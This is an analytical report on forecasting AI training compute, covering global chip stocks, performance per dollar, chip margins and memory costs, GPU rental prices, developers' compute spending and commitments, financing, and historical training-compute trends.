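Chip counts are easily confused with computing power measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the global stock had passed 15 million H100e by January 2026. In August, *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, put the stock at about 20 million chips and forecast that it would double every nine months, reaching 200 million by the end of 2028. The stock in H100e was probably nearer 24 million by the middle of the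 year, so the 20 million is more likely a count of physical chips. But the nine-month doubling time is for the computing power of new sales. The number of chips grows more slowly because each new generation is faster, so the forecast of 200 million chips is probably too high.

All these figures depend on estimated sales. For NVIDIA, Epoch AI divides the company's reported revenue by estimated prices. This gave 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.5 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding versions made for China. NVIDIA's chief executive put the totals at 4 million and 3 million, which is good agreement for a method based on press reports of prices. The estimates for Amazon's chips are much weaker because they rely on indirect evidence.

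Epoch AI tries to count chips when they are delivered and ready to install, so its totals can include chips that aren't running yet. It also doesn't subtract the chips that companies retire. The omission makes little difference while the stock is growing so fast, because most of the capacity is only a year or two old, but it would matter more if sales levelled off.

Not all chips in operation are available for training either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separates how much capacity exists from who owns it and who uses it, and divides the leading developers' use into research, training and inference. Much of the world's capacity belongs to companies that don't train leading models. OpenAI's computing power grew around 4× per year in 2024 and 2025, and in 2025 it grew faster than the world's stock did. A developer's computing power can grow faster than the world's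 supply if the developer takes a larger share of it, so one company's training runs can grow at a different rate from chip sales for several years.

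## Performance per dollar

Forecasting training compute from a budget requires an estimate of performance per dollar, which is throughput divided by price. This ratio can improve even while chips become much more expensive. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives prices of $5,700 for the P100 in 2016 and $34,000 for the H100 in 2022, yet finds that the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar. That figure seems to compare the P100's 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed. If both chips use 16-bit numbers, the gain is about half as large.

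### Which price, and which chip

A chip's buyer pays for a rate, in FLOP/s, for as long as the chip lasts, while a renter pays for a number of chip-hours, and so a fixed number of operations. A forecaster who starts from purchase prices therefore has to assume how long the chip will last. If an H100 costs $26,000 and runs around the clock, it costs 74 cents an hour over four years, or 99 cents over three, before electricity, servers and buildings.

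*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites a 2023 SemiAnalysis estimate that put the eight chips in an H100 server at about $24,000 each and the whole server at about $34,000 per chip. Using the server price instead of the chip price lowers performance per dollar by about 30%, but it changes the growth rate only if chip and server prices grow at different rates.

Advertised prices can also be misleading because large customers negotiate. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that actual H100 rentals in mid-October cost $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

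The best chip on sale can offer far more performance per dollar than the average chip companies buy. In the last quarter of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times as much as the average AI chip sold.

Adjusting for inflation makes performance per dollar grow faster, because the same dollar price is worth less each year. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses the US consumer price index, which shows what else the money could have bought. Epoch AI used a producer price index for the data industry in an earlier comparison. A forecast has to use the same kind of dollars for spending and performance per dollar, because combining nominal growth in spending with inflation-adjusted growth in performance per dollar would count inflation as extra computing.

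### What the average dollar bought, 2023–2025

The most detailed estimate dates from August 2026. Epoch AI combined its quarterly sales data with prices for 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it calculated

performance per dollar = total TPP of the chips sold ÷ total dollars spent on them

where TPP is a chip's peak throughput multiplied by the bit width of its numbers. The prices are for chips without servers, in constant 2025 dollars. Most chips keep one price throughout, but the H100's falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

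Epoch AI's figures for the last quarter of 2025 show how the average works. The scores are relative to an H100 at its 2025 price.

| Chip | Spending (billion 2025 dollars) | Performance per dollar | Spending × performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100/H200 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| GB200 | 15.51 | 1.76 | 27.3 |
| GB300 | 32.03 | 2.33 | 74.6 |
| Trainium2 (Amazon) | 1.34 | 4.38 | 5.9 |
| TPU v6e | 1.63 | 5.88 | 9.6 |
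| Other | 9.00 | 2.42 | 21.8 |
| Total | 60.12 | – | 139.8 |

Dividing 139.8 by 60.12 gives 2.32, so the average dollar bought 2.32 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100. An H100 provides about 6.1 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar, so the average is about 1.4 × 10^12, the figure Epoch AI reports.

Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the 12 quarters and found that performance per dollar grew 49% per year (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. But it rose only about 6% per year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

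The same calculation for the first quarter of 2023 gives an average of 0.92. Growth from there to 2.32 is only 40% per year. The fitted trend is steeper because the flat year that followed pulls its starting point well below the actual value for that quarter. The 49% figure mostly reflects a single change of chip generation, which is weak evidence for a long-term rate.

The number format also affects the result, although TPP is meant to correct for it. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the B300 is about 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, rather than the usual two times, so its TPP is about 1.5 times as high at 4 bits. Epoch AI's score of 2.33 for the GB300 appears to rely on the 4-bit figure. At the price of $38,000–49,000 that You and colleagues estimate, that score implies a TPP of around 60,000, whereas the chip's 8-bit TPP is about 40,000.

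With 8-bit numbers, the GB300 would score about 1.55, lower than the older and cheaper GB200. Recalculating the series this way reduces the average at the end of 2025 from 2.32 to 1.91, and the fitted growth rate from 49% to about 40% per year. The lower rate is probably a better guide for training, because there is still little evidence that developers can train large models with 4-bit numbers.

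### How profit margins distort the measure

A chip's price includes its seller's profit. Gross margin is the share of the price left after production costs, so

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates a gross margin of about 80% on the chip, which implies a price of about $32,000. At a 60% margin, the same chip would sell for about $16,000, and its performance per dollar would double.

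NVIDIA's margins don't seem to have driven the recent trend. NVIDIA (2025) reported a company-wide gross margin of 73.4% for the quarter ending in October 2025, down from 74.6% a year earlier. If production costs had stayed the same, that change would have lowered prices by only about 5%.

Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Epoch AI prices NVIDIA's chips at what outside customers pay, but it prices Google's and Amazon's at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, whose gross margin on them is probably about 60%. A TPU v6e costs $1,600–1,900 to make, and Google pays about $4,100 for it. At an 80% margin, it would sell for nearly $9,000, and its performance-per-dollar score would fall from 5.88 to about 2.8. Most of its apparent lead over the GB300 therefore comes from the lower margin.

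The average can also change because buyers choose different chips. If they had moved $10 billion from GB300s to TPU v6es in the last quarter of 2025, average performance per dollar would have been 25% higher without any new technology. Export policy has a similar effect. The H20, NVIDIA's weakened chip for China, scored only 0.32, and the US government blocked its sale in April 2025. Leaving it out of the previous quarter's sales would have raised that quarter's average by 9%.

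A chip's score can rise even if the chip doesn't change. The H100's score rose from 0.80 in early 2023 to 1.00 at the end of 2025 because NVIDIA lowered the price and inflation reduced the value of the dollar.

For some forecasts, it doesn't matter how a chip's price divides into cost and profit, because a developer that pays $32,000 gets the same computing power either way. But a forecaster who extrapolates the trend in performance per dollar is also guessing at future margins. Margins can't keep falling forever, and a shift from NVIDIA's chips to Google's can happen only once.

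### Memory costs and rental prices

Memory now affects the cost of an AI chip more than transistors do. A B200 costs $6,400 to make, of which about $2,900 goes on high-bandwidth memory, $1,100 on packaging and less than 15% on the logic dies. Halving the cost of the logic dies would therefore reduce the production cost by at most about 7%, while a 50% rise in the price of memory would raise it by 23%. The chip's price would also rise by 23% if NVIDIA kept its gross margin.

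Somala (2026), in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, found that memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025 across NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon. Part of the increase is because newer chips contain more memory, but memory was also in short supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists memory and packaging, not logic dies, as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025.

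The shortage seems to have continued. NVIDIA's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity grew from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to October 2026, mainly because of multiyear memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). NVIDIA's gross margin was 74.8% that quarter, so the company has probably passed any increase in memory costs on to its customers.

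Epoch AI's price series ends in 2025, so it excludes all of this, as well as Rubin, which brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. Whether Rubin improves performance per dollar depends on its price and on the number format. If it cost twice as much as a GB300, its performance per dollar would be 75% higher with 8-bit numbers but 20% lower with 16-bit numbers.

GPU rental prices rose in 2026. The Russian news report *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) cites data from the research firm Silicon Data in which the H100 rose from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 by August, and the B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80.

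Other data show larger increases. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports figures that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz took from another data company, Ornn, showing that between January and the autumn, rents rose 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour. These sources all show prices rising, but at different rates, probably because they cover different contracts and providers.

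A 35% higher rent means a dollar buys 26% less computing on the same chip, so performance per dollar fell for renters in 2026. Rents respond quickly to demand, so they are a poor basis for extrapolating technological progress, but they still matter to a developer that has to rent chips this year.

Companies that already owned chips avoided most of the increase. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* put a large cloud company's cost of owning a B200 at $1.73 an hour in July 2026, less than a third of the rent that Silicon Data reported in August.

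A B200 cost 42% more to own than an H200 and had about 2.3 times the peak 8-bit throughput, which on paper is more than 60% more performance per dollar. But when SemiAnalysis ran a version of the Chinese model Kimi K2 on both chips, each token cost only 10% less on the B200. The test covered inference with one set of settings, so it is weak evidence about training, but it shows that real savings can fall far short of what the specifications imply.

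### Why other estimates differ

In 2015, Grace estimated that computing became ten times cheaper every four years. Grace (2017) repeated the estimate with newer data and found that a tenfold drop in price now took about twelve years. This sharp slowdown appeared in both the theoretical performance of graphics chips and a collection of processor benchmark results, but she called the data "a real mess". Different sources gave conflicting prices, and computing looked cheaper than earlier trends implied even though its price was falling more slowly.

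Her data came too early to show the effect of the matrix units NVIDIA introduced in 2017. A forecaster who extrapolated the slower rate would have missed the large gains those units brought to AI. The slowdown was probably real for other kinds of computing.

Later studies focused on AI chips. Epoch AI's 2023 hardware study (copy posted by ALLPCB) found that the performance per dollar of machine-learning GPUs doubled every 2.1 years. Epoch AI's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) reported a slower rate.

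Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the release prices of NVIDIA's data-centre chips doubled every 5.03 years. Combining this with their doubling time of 1.43 years for 16-bit throughput gives a rate for performance per dollar:

1 ÷ 1.43 − 1 ÷ 5.03 = 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 doublings per year

Performance per dollar therefore doubled every two years, growing 41% per year. This figure combines two trends published by Del Sozzo and colleagues, who also fitted throughput per dollar directly and got 40.8% per year. The direct fit left out about a third of the chips because the team could find no price for them. For the fastest chip of each year, prices rose by 22.7% per year instead of 14.8%, so performance per dollar grew a little more slowly.

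| Estimate | What it covers | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, earlier trend | computing in general, about two decades | 78% | 1.2 years |
| Grace, newer data | graphics chips and processors, years before 2017 | 21% | 3.6 years |
| ALLPCB's copy of Epoch AI's 2023 study | machine-learning GPUs | 39% | 2.1 years |
| Rahman | AI chips of many kinds | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA data-centre chips at 16 bits, 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years |
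| Epoch AI, August 2026 | average dollar spent, 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| The same, with the GB300 at 8 bits | average dollar spent, 2023–2025 | 40% | 2.1 years |

Over ten years, growth of 30% per year multiplies performance per dollar by 14, and growth of 49% multiplies it by 54.

Del Sozzo and colleagues' 41% differs from Epoch AI's 30% mostly because the two teams treat matrix units differently and cover different chips, which is also why their throughput estimates differ. The August 2026 estimate weights each chip by the money spent on it, so rarely used chips no longer count as much as popular ones, but it covers only three years.

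Inflation accounts for a smaller part of the differences. Del Sozzo and colleagues used nominal prices, so their rate would be somewhat higher in constant dollars. Switching the August 2026 estimate to nominal dollars lowers its growth rate from 49% to 45% per year.

### Does Moore's Law survive as a price trend?

Some people argue that Moore's Law still holds for the price of computing, even though transistor density is growing more slowly. Recent figures seem to support them. Performance per dollar on NVIDIA's data-centre chips has doubled about every two years for almost two decades, which is the pace Moore predicted in 1975 for components per chip.

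Cheaper transistors explain little of this improvement. The silicon cost per transistor in NVIDIA's chips fell by an average of only about 6% per year from 2016 to 2026. At that rate, a dollar buys almost twice as many transistors after ten years, whereas performance per dollar that doubles every two years grows 32-fold. Most of the improvement came from matrix units and narrower number formats. Epoch AI wrote in November 2026 that the formats had little or no room left to shrink.

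The trend also applies only to arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory size per dollar grew 9% per year and memory bandwidth per dollar about 8%, doubling every eight to nine years. The cost of running a model whose speed is limited mainly by memory has therefore fallen much more slowly than the cost of peak throughput.

A cautious forecast would leave out further gains from narrower number formats and use throughput at 16 bits, which grew 1.42× per year from the H100 to Rubin. If this continues and chip prices keep rising 15% per year, performance per dollar will grow about 24% per year and double every 3.3 years. That is slower than Moore's Law, so growth in training compute would depend even more on how much developers are willing to spend.

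## Spending on compute

A forecast based on budgets also has to predict how much developers will spend. Published figures for 2026 run from a few hundred million dollars to more than $700 billion, mainly because people use "AI spending" for four different things:

1. The amortised cost of one final training run, the run that produces a released model. The estimate charges the run only for the part of the hardware's value that it uses up.
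2. A developer's research compute, which also includes experiments, failed runs and generating training data.
3. A developer's total compute bill, which also includes serving users.
4. The capital expenditure of cloud companies, which buy chips, buildings and power equipment and rent much of the capacity to others.

| Kind of spending | Latest figure | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| One final training run | about $400 million, the highest published estimate as of July 2026 | 2.4× from 2016 to 2023; now 3.5× according to Epoch AI |
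| Research compute | at least $5.9 billion, Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 4.9× over one year |
| Total compute bill | $9.8 billion, Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | about 4× since 2023 (OpenAI about 3×) |
| Capital expenditure | about $720 billion, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | about 1.7× |

The fourth kind overlaps with the other three. When Amazon buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, the purchase appears in Amazon's capital expenditure and the rent appears later in Anthropic's compute bill. Adding the two would count the same chips twice.

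### The cost of one training run

A developer can use its chips again after a run, so the full purchase price would overstate what the run cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, charged each run for the value its hardware lost while the run was going on. Their method works like this for the invented run used earlier, with 10,000 chips running for 2,400 hours:

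1. Price the hardware. At $34,000 per chip for a complete server, plus 23% for the network between servers, each chip costs about $42,000.
2. Mark it down to the start of the run. Hardware loses value because newer chips do the same work for less, and the study put this loss at 28% per year. If the run starts a year after the chip came out, each chip is worth about $30,000.
3. Charge for the time used. The run takes 24 million chip-hours, or 2,740 chip-years. A 28% loss over a full year corresponds to a continuous rate of 32%, so the charge is 2,740 × $30,300 × 0.32, or about $27 million.
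4. Add energy. If each chip and its share of the server draw 1 kilowatt, cooling and power distribution add 10%, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill is about $2 million.

The run therefore costs about $29 million. Buying the cluster would cost about $420 million, and renting it at $2 per chip-hour would cost $48 million. Cottier and colleagues found similar gaps for real models. They estimated that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy, while the final run cost $40 million. On average, estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high as those from their method.

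The team calculated staff costs separately, and for only four models. They multiplied the number of contributors by the share of their time spent on the model, their pay and the length of the project. They also multiplied the compute of the final run by 1.2 to 4 to cover experiments, which raised GPT-4's hardware cost to about $90 million. Staff accounted for 29–49% of the total cost of developing the four models, and energy for only 2–6%. The staff figures are rough, because the team mostly had to guess how much time each contributor spent and took pay from public salary websites.

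The depreciation rate is also questionable. H100 rents rose during 2026, so an ageing chip could rent for more than it had a year before, even though the formula reduces its value by 28% over that year. The choice of rate affects the estimated cost of a single run more than the trend. The team found that costs grew 2.5× per year using rental prices, compared with 2.4× using its main method (90% interval 2.0× to 2.9×). Excluding models trained on Google's TPUs, whose cost nobody outside Google knows well, raised the growth rate to about 3× per year.

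Epoch AI now says training costs are rising 3.5× per year. Its dashboard gives no method, period or margin of error, but two checks support the figure. Dividing the growth in training compute (5× per year) by the growth in performance per dollar (1.49× per year) gives 3.4×, although the two rates cover different periods. The total compute bills of OpenAI and Anthropic have also grown 3–4× per year.

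The published costs of individual runs have grown more slowly. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database, shows that the cost of the most expensive run grew about tenfold between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and July 2026. That is 2× per year, whereas growth of 3.5× per year would have produced a 65-fold increase. Cottier and colleagues expected the most expensive publicly announced model to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, but tenfold growth from GPT-4 gives only about $400 million.

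Developers keep most details of their latest models private, so the database probably misses some expensive runs. Even so, the 3.5× growth rate is better supported for developers' budgets than for the cost of a single run.

### Developers' compute bills

Total spending is easier to observe. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about 4× per year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's about 3× per year.

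The Anthropic figures can be checked against the filing the company made before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives a compute bill of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, the bill for the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* adds a figure of $7.3 billion for the whole of 2025, from leaked pre-IPO numbers. Subtracting these totals from one another, and using the ratio of revenue to compute spending that Tom's Hardware reports for the second quarter, gives a quarterly series:

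| Quarter | Compute bill | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $2.0 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Q4 2025 | $2.9 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $3.4 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $9.8 billion | $17.0 billion |

The bill grew 4.8× in the year to the third quarter of 2026, a little faster than the longer trend.

OpenAI has not published a filing, so its figures are less reliable. Investor documents seen by journalists put its 2024 compute spending at roughly $7 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites press reports of $16 billion for 2025 and testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026. On these figures, its spending grows about 2.7× per year from 2024 to 2026.

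The press also obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025. Cape Fear Advisors notes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. This fits the $16 billion reasonably well, although some of the payments may have been for things other than compute.

Press figures have been close to those in filings that appeared later. Epoch AI used reports from late 2025 to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference that year. The total of $6.8 billion is within 7% of the $7.3 billion that later leaked.

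Forecasters like spending partly because auditors check companies' annual accounts, whereas nobody audits an outsider's estimate of a model's training compute. Quarterly figures usually get only a lighter review. Anthropic's total spending on compute is more certain than the split between training, research and serving users, because the company runs all its work on one shared pool of chips and does not disclose how it divides the cost.

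### How much goes to training

Final training runs seem to account for only a small part of compute spending. The documents on OpenAI's 2024 spending listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The $1 billion was one year's share of a research cost that the company was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the combined research and training budget $5 billion.

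Epoch AI estimated that about $500 million of OpenAI's compute spending went to the final training runs of the models it released. GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of that $500 million. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of those ranges gives about $390 million.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong. They converted the training compute of each company's released models into dollars using assumed ranges for utilisation and rental prices.

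| Developer | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends largely on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu also point out that these are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

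Anthropic's filing shows how quickly the split can change. Serving customers took 44% of its compute spending in the first half of 2025 and 27% a year later. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Anthropic's models took at most another 7% in the later period. That leaves at least 66% for training, research and the company's own use of its models, up from about 52%. Spending on this part grew 4.9× over the year, while total compute spending grew 3.8×.

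This is a serious objection to using total spending on compute to forecast training, but part of it is easy to answer. Research already takes two thirds of Anthropic's compute, so a shift from serving to research could raise research compute by a factor of 1.5 at most, and only once.

Changes in the share of research compute that goes to final training runs are a bigger problem. OpenAI spent about a tenth of its 2024 research budget on final runs, so it could in principle have made them several times larger without spending more overall. If the share doubled over two years, the yearly growth factor for spending on final runs would be about 1.4 times that of the research budget. The share could also fall if experiments became more valuable.

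Forecasters can at least state their assumptions about how compute is used. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, predicts what share of a leading developer's compute will go to training runs (about 20%), research experiments (35%), synthetic data and outside customers. These shares are guesses, but readers can replace them when companies publish better figures.

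### What the cloud companies are building

Capital expenditure is much larger than any developer's compute bill and has grown more slowly. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' AI spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. In November, Dagens PS's Swedish report *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* cited a Reuters figure of more than 7.3 trillion kronor for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, or about $720 billion at the exchange rate implied by the article's figure for Anthropic's commitments.

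In May 2026 Epoch AI described these companies' capital expenditure as growing at a fairly steady 70% per year. In a February headline, it reported that this spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release. If that covers early 2023 to the end of 2025, the growth rate is also about 70% per year.

Developers' spending on compute can grow faster than this rate while their share of the world's capacity is rising. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

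Much of the money goes to things other than chips. Axios notes that some pays for data centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and that servers make up 60% of its total cost of ownership. A forecaster who assumed that a whole year's capital expenditure went to chips would overestimate how much computing power it bought.

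A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so spending on buildings and power can rise long before the chips arrive. This delay makes capital expenditure a poor measure of the current year's compute, but it also gives forecasters early warning, since developers can't install chips next year in a data centre that nobody has started building.

### Spending that companies have already promised

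Anthropic books most of its compute 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. By November 2026 the company had committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within 12 months.

The $70 billion in commitments for the next year is the more useful figure for a forecast, because forecasters rarely know this much about the next year of a trend. Anthropic spent about $21.7 billion on compute in the 12 months to September 2026, so the commitments are already 3.2 times that amount. Growth of 4× would require about $87 billion, and the commitments cover about four fifths of it.

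But companies don't always spend what they have announced. Big Technology reported that about 80% of the $518 billion in the leaked numbers was non-cancellable. The exceptions can be large:

- Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Once its initial periods end in early 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. A full year at that rate would be about $37 billion, so this one contract could account for as much as half of the $70 billion.
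- Nscale, a cloud company, bills only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted.
- A deal for AMD's chips, which could exceed $20 billion, has no fixed dollar commitment.

The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"* reported that OpenAI announced partnerships in 2025 for more than 30 gigawatts of capacity, many with unclear terms. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would cost over $1.1 trillion, more than 20 times what OpenAI planned to spend in 2026. Amounts due within a year or two under binding contracts are therefore a much better basis for a forecast than the announced totals.

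Companies can also spend more than they planned. In *The great compute crunch*, Kim (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI and Anthropic expected to spend nearly $65 billion between them in 2026. If OpenAI's share was the $50 billion that Brockman mentioned, Anthropic planned to spend about $15 billion. It had spent more than that by the end of September.

Higher prices may explain part of the overshoot. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, when demand exceeded its capacity, and said it cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. Its computing power may therefore have grown less than its bill. Long contracts limit this problem because most of the bill doesn't change with monthly rental prices. But a forecaster who starts from a quarter with many short-term purchases should adjust for the higher price.

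### Revenue, credit and the size of the economy

Spending has limits that outsiders can estimate, and the most immediate is revenue. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that if he bought $1 trillion of compute for the end of 2027 and revenue was only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. A developer has to order compute before it knows its revenue, so it can't safely order as much as its most optimistic forecast would justify.

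Revenue has so far kept up with spending on compute. You and Bye (2026) estimate in *An update on AI’s most important number* that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* reports that Anthropic's quarterly growth then fell from 144% to 47%. That is still 4.7× per year, enough to pay for a compute bill that grows 4× per year. At 20% per quarter, revenue would only double each year, and growth in compute spending would eventually have to slow too. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* estimates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has committed to spend.

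A developer can spend more than it earns for as long as investors cover the difference. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were 2.6 times its revenue of $13 billion. OpenAI still plans for slower growth in spending. Investor.bg's *Какво се крие зад финансите на OpenAI и Anthropic преди предстоящите IPO-та*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI expects to spend $121 billion on research compute in 2028. That would be growth of 2.2× per year from Epoch AI's estimate of $5 billion for 2024.

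Credit lets developers use capacity long before they could afford to buy it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt funding a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders provided $15.2 billion for five data centres and $34.5 billion for TPU systems, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic.

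Suppliers guarantee much of this debt. If Anthropic stops paying for the TPU systems, Broadcom will cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the loans. The largest guaranteed part, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. The unguaranteed loans also come due later, so the guarantee explains only part of the difference in rates. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would cost another $660 million a year in interest.

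Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit compute growth in the near term. That seems right for Anthropic, which had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, almost twice what it owed for the following year. Over a longer period, the guarantees from Broadcom and Google are a weakness, because if demand for AI fell sharply, both companies could lose sales while having to cover their customers' defaults.

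The cloud companies are also running short of spare cash. In June, Epoch AI projected that the capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. That quarter, Alphabet spent the equivalent of about $9 billion more than it took in, according to Dagens PS. For their spending to keep growing by 70% per year, these companies would have to borrow more, use up their reserves or earn much more from AI.

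The size of the economy ultimately limits spending on compute. Epoch AI expected AI capital expenditure to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. It also considered a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. They would be using about 80% of the total within five years, and after that their compute could grow only as fast as the total.

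For the total itself to grow 4× per year, capital expenditure would then have to grow about 2.7× per year if performance per dollar kept improving by 49% per year. Starting from $1 trillion, capital expenditure would reach $19 trillion after three years, close to a fifth of today's world economy. If it instead kept growing at the recent 70% per year, it would reach about $5 trillion.

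## Direct estimates of training compute

With direct estimates, a forecaster doesn't have to guess how much of a developer's budget will go to the final training run of its next model, or how much computing that money will buy. Researchers estimate the training compute of each published model, either from the chips used to train it or from its parameters and data, and plot the results against release dates. They then fit a straight line to the logarithms of the estimates, and its slope gives the growth rate. The slope depends heavily on which models they plot.

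### Which models belong on the chart

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) made this approach famous. It plotted 15 models from 2012 to 2017 and found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown 11.5× per year. Compute grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program. OpenAI's researchers chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate. They aimed to be right within a factor of 2 or 3, which is enough to measure a 300,000-fold increase.

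The trend ended almost immediately. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which came out in May 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero, according to a 2021 analysis that Sevilla and colleagues cite. Had the trend continued, training compute would have grown nearly 600-fold between the two models.

Sevilla's team collected 123 milestone models from 1952 to 2022 and divided the period into three eras. Before 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months, close to the pace of Moore's Law. From 2010 it doubled every 5.7 months, growing 4.3× per year. In late 2015 a separate group of very large models appeared, with training compute about 100 times above the existing trend. Their compute doubled only every 9.9 months, growing 2.3× per year.

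This explains why the OpenAI trend was so steep. OpenAI drew its line from ordinary models in 2012 to the first of the giant models in 2017, so it treated a one-time jump as steady growth. But the third era is the weakest part of the 2022 study. The team chose the giant models by intuition and afterwards found a statistical rule to justify the choice. The study has only 16 giant models, and in another version of the fit, which used 19, the doubling time could be anywhere from 8 to 26 months.

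In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with three times as many estimates. It counted a model as notable if it was highly cited, set a record on a recognised benchmark, was historically important or had many users. It classed a model as frontier if its training compute was among the ten highest when it was released.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7× to 4.6× |
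| Top 10 of any kind | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9× to 5.7× |
| Top 10, without two AlphaGo models | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6× to 4.9× |
| Top 10, with the AlphaGo models | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× | 2.8× to 4.1× |
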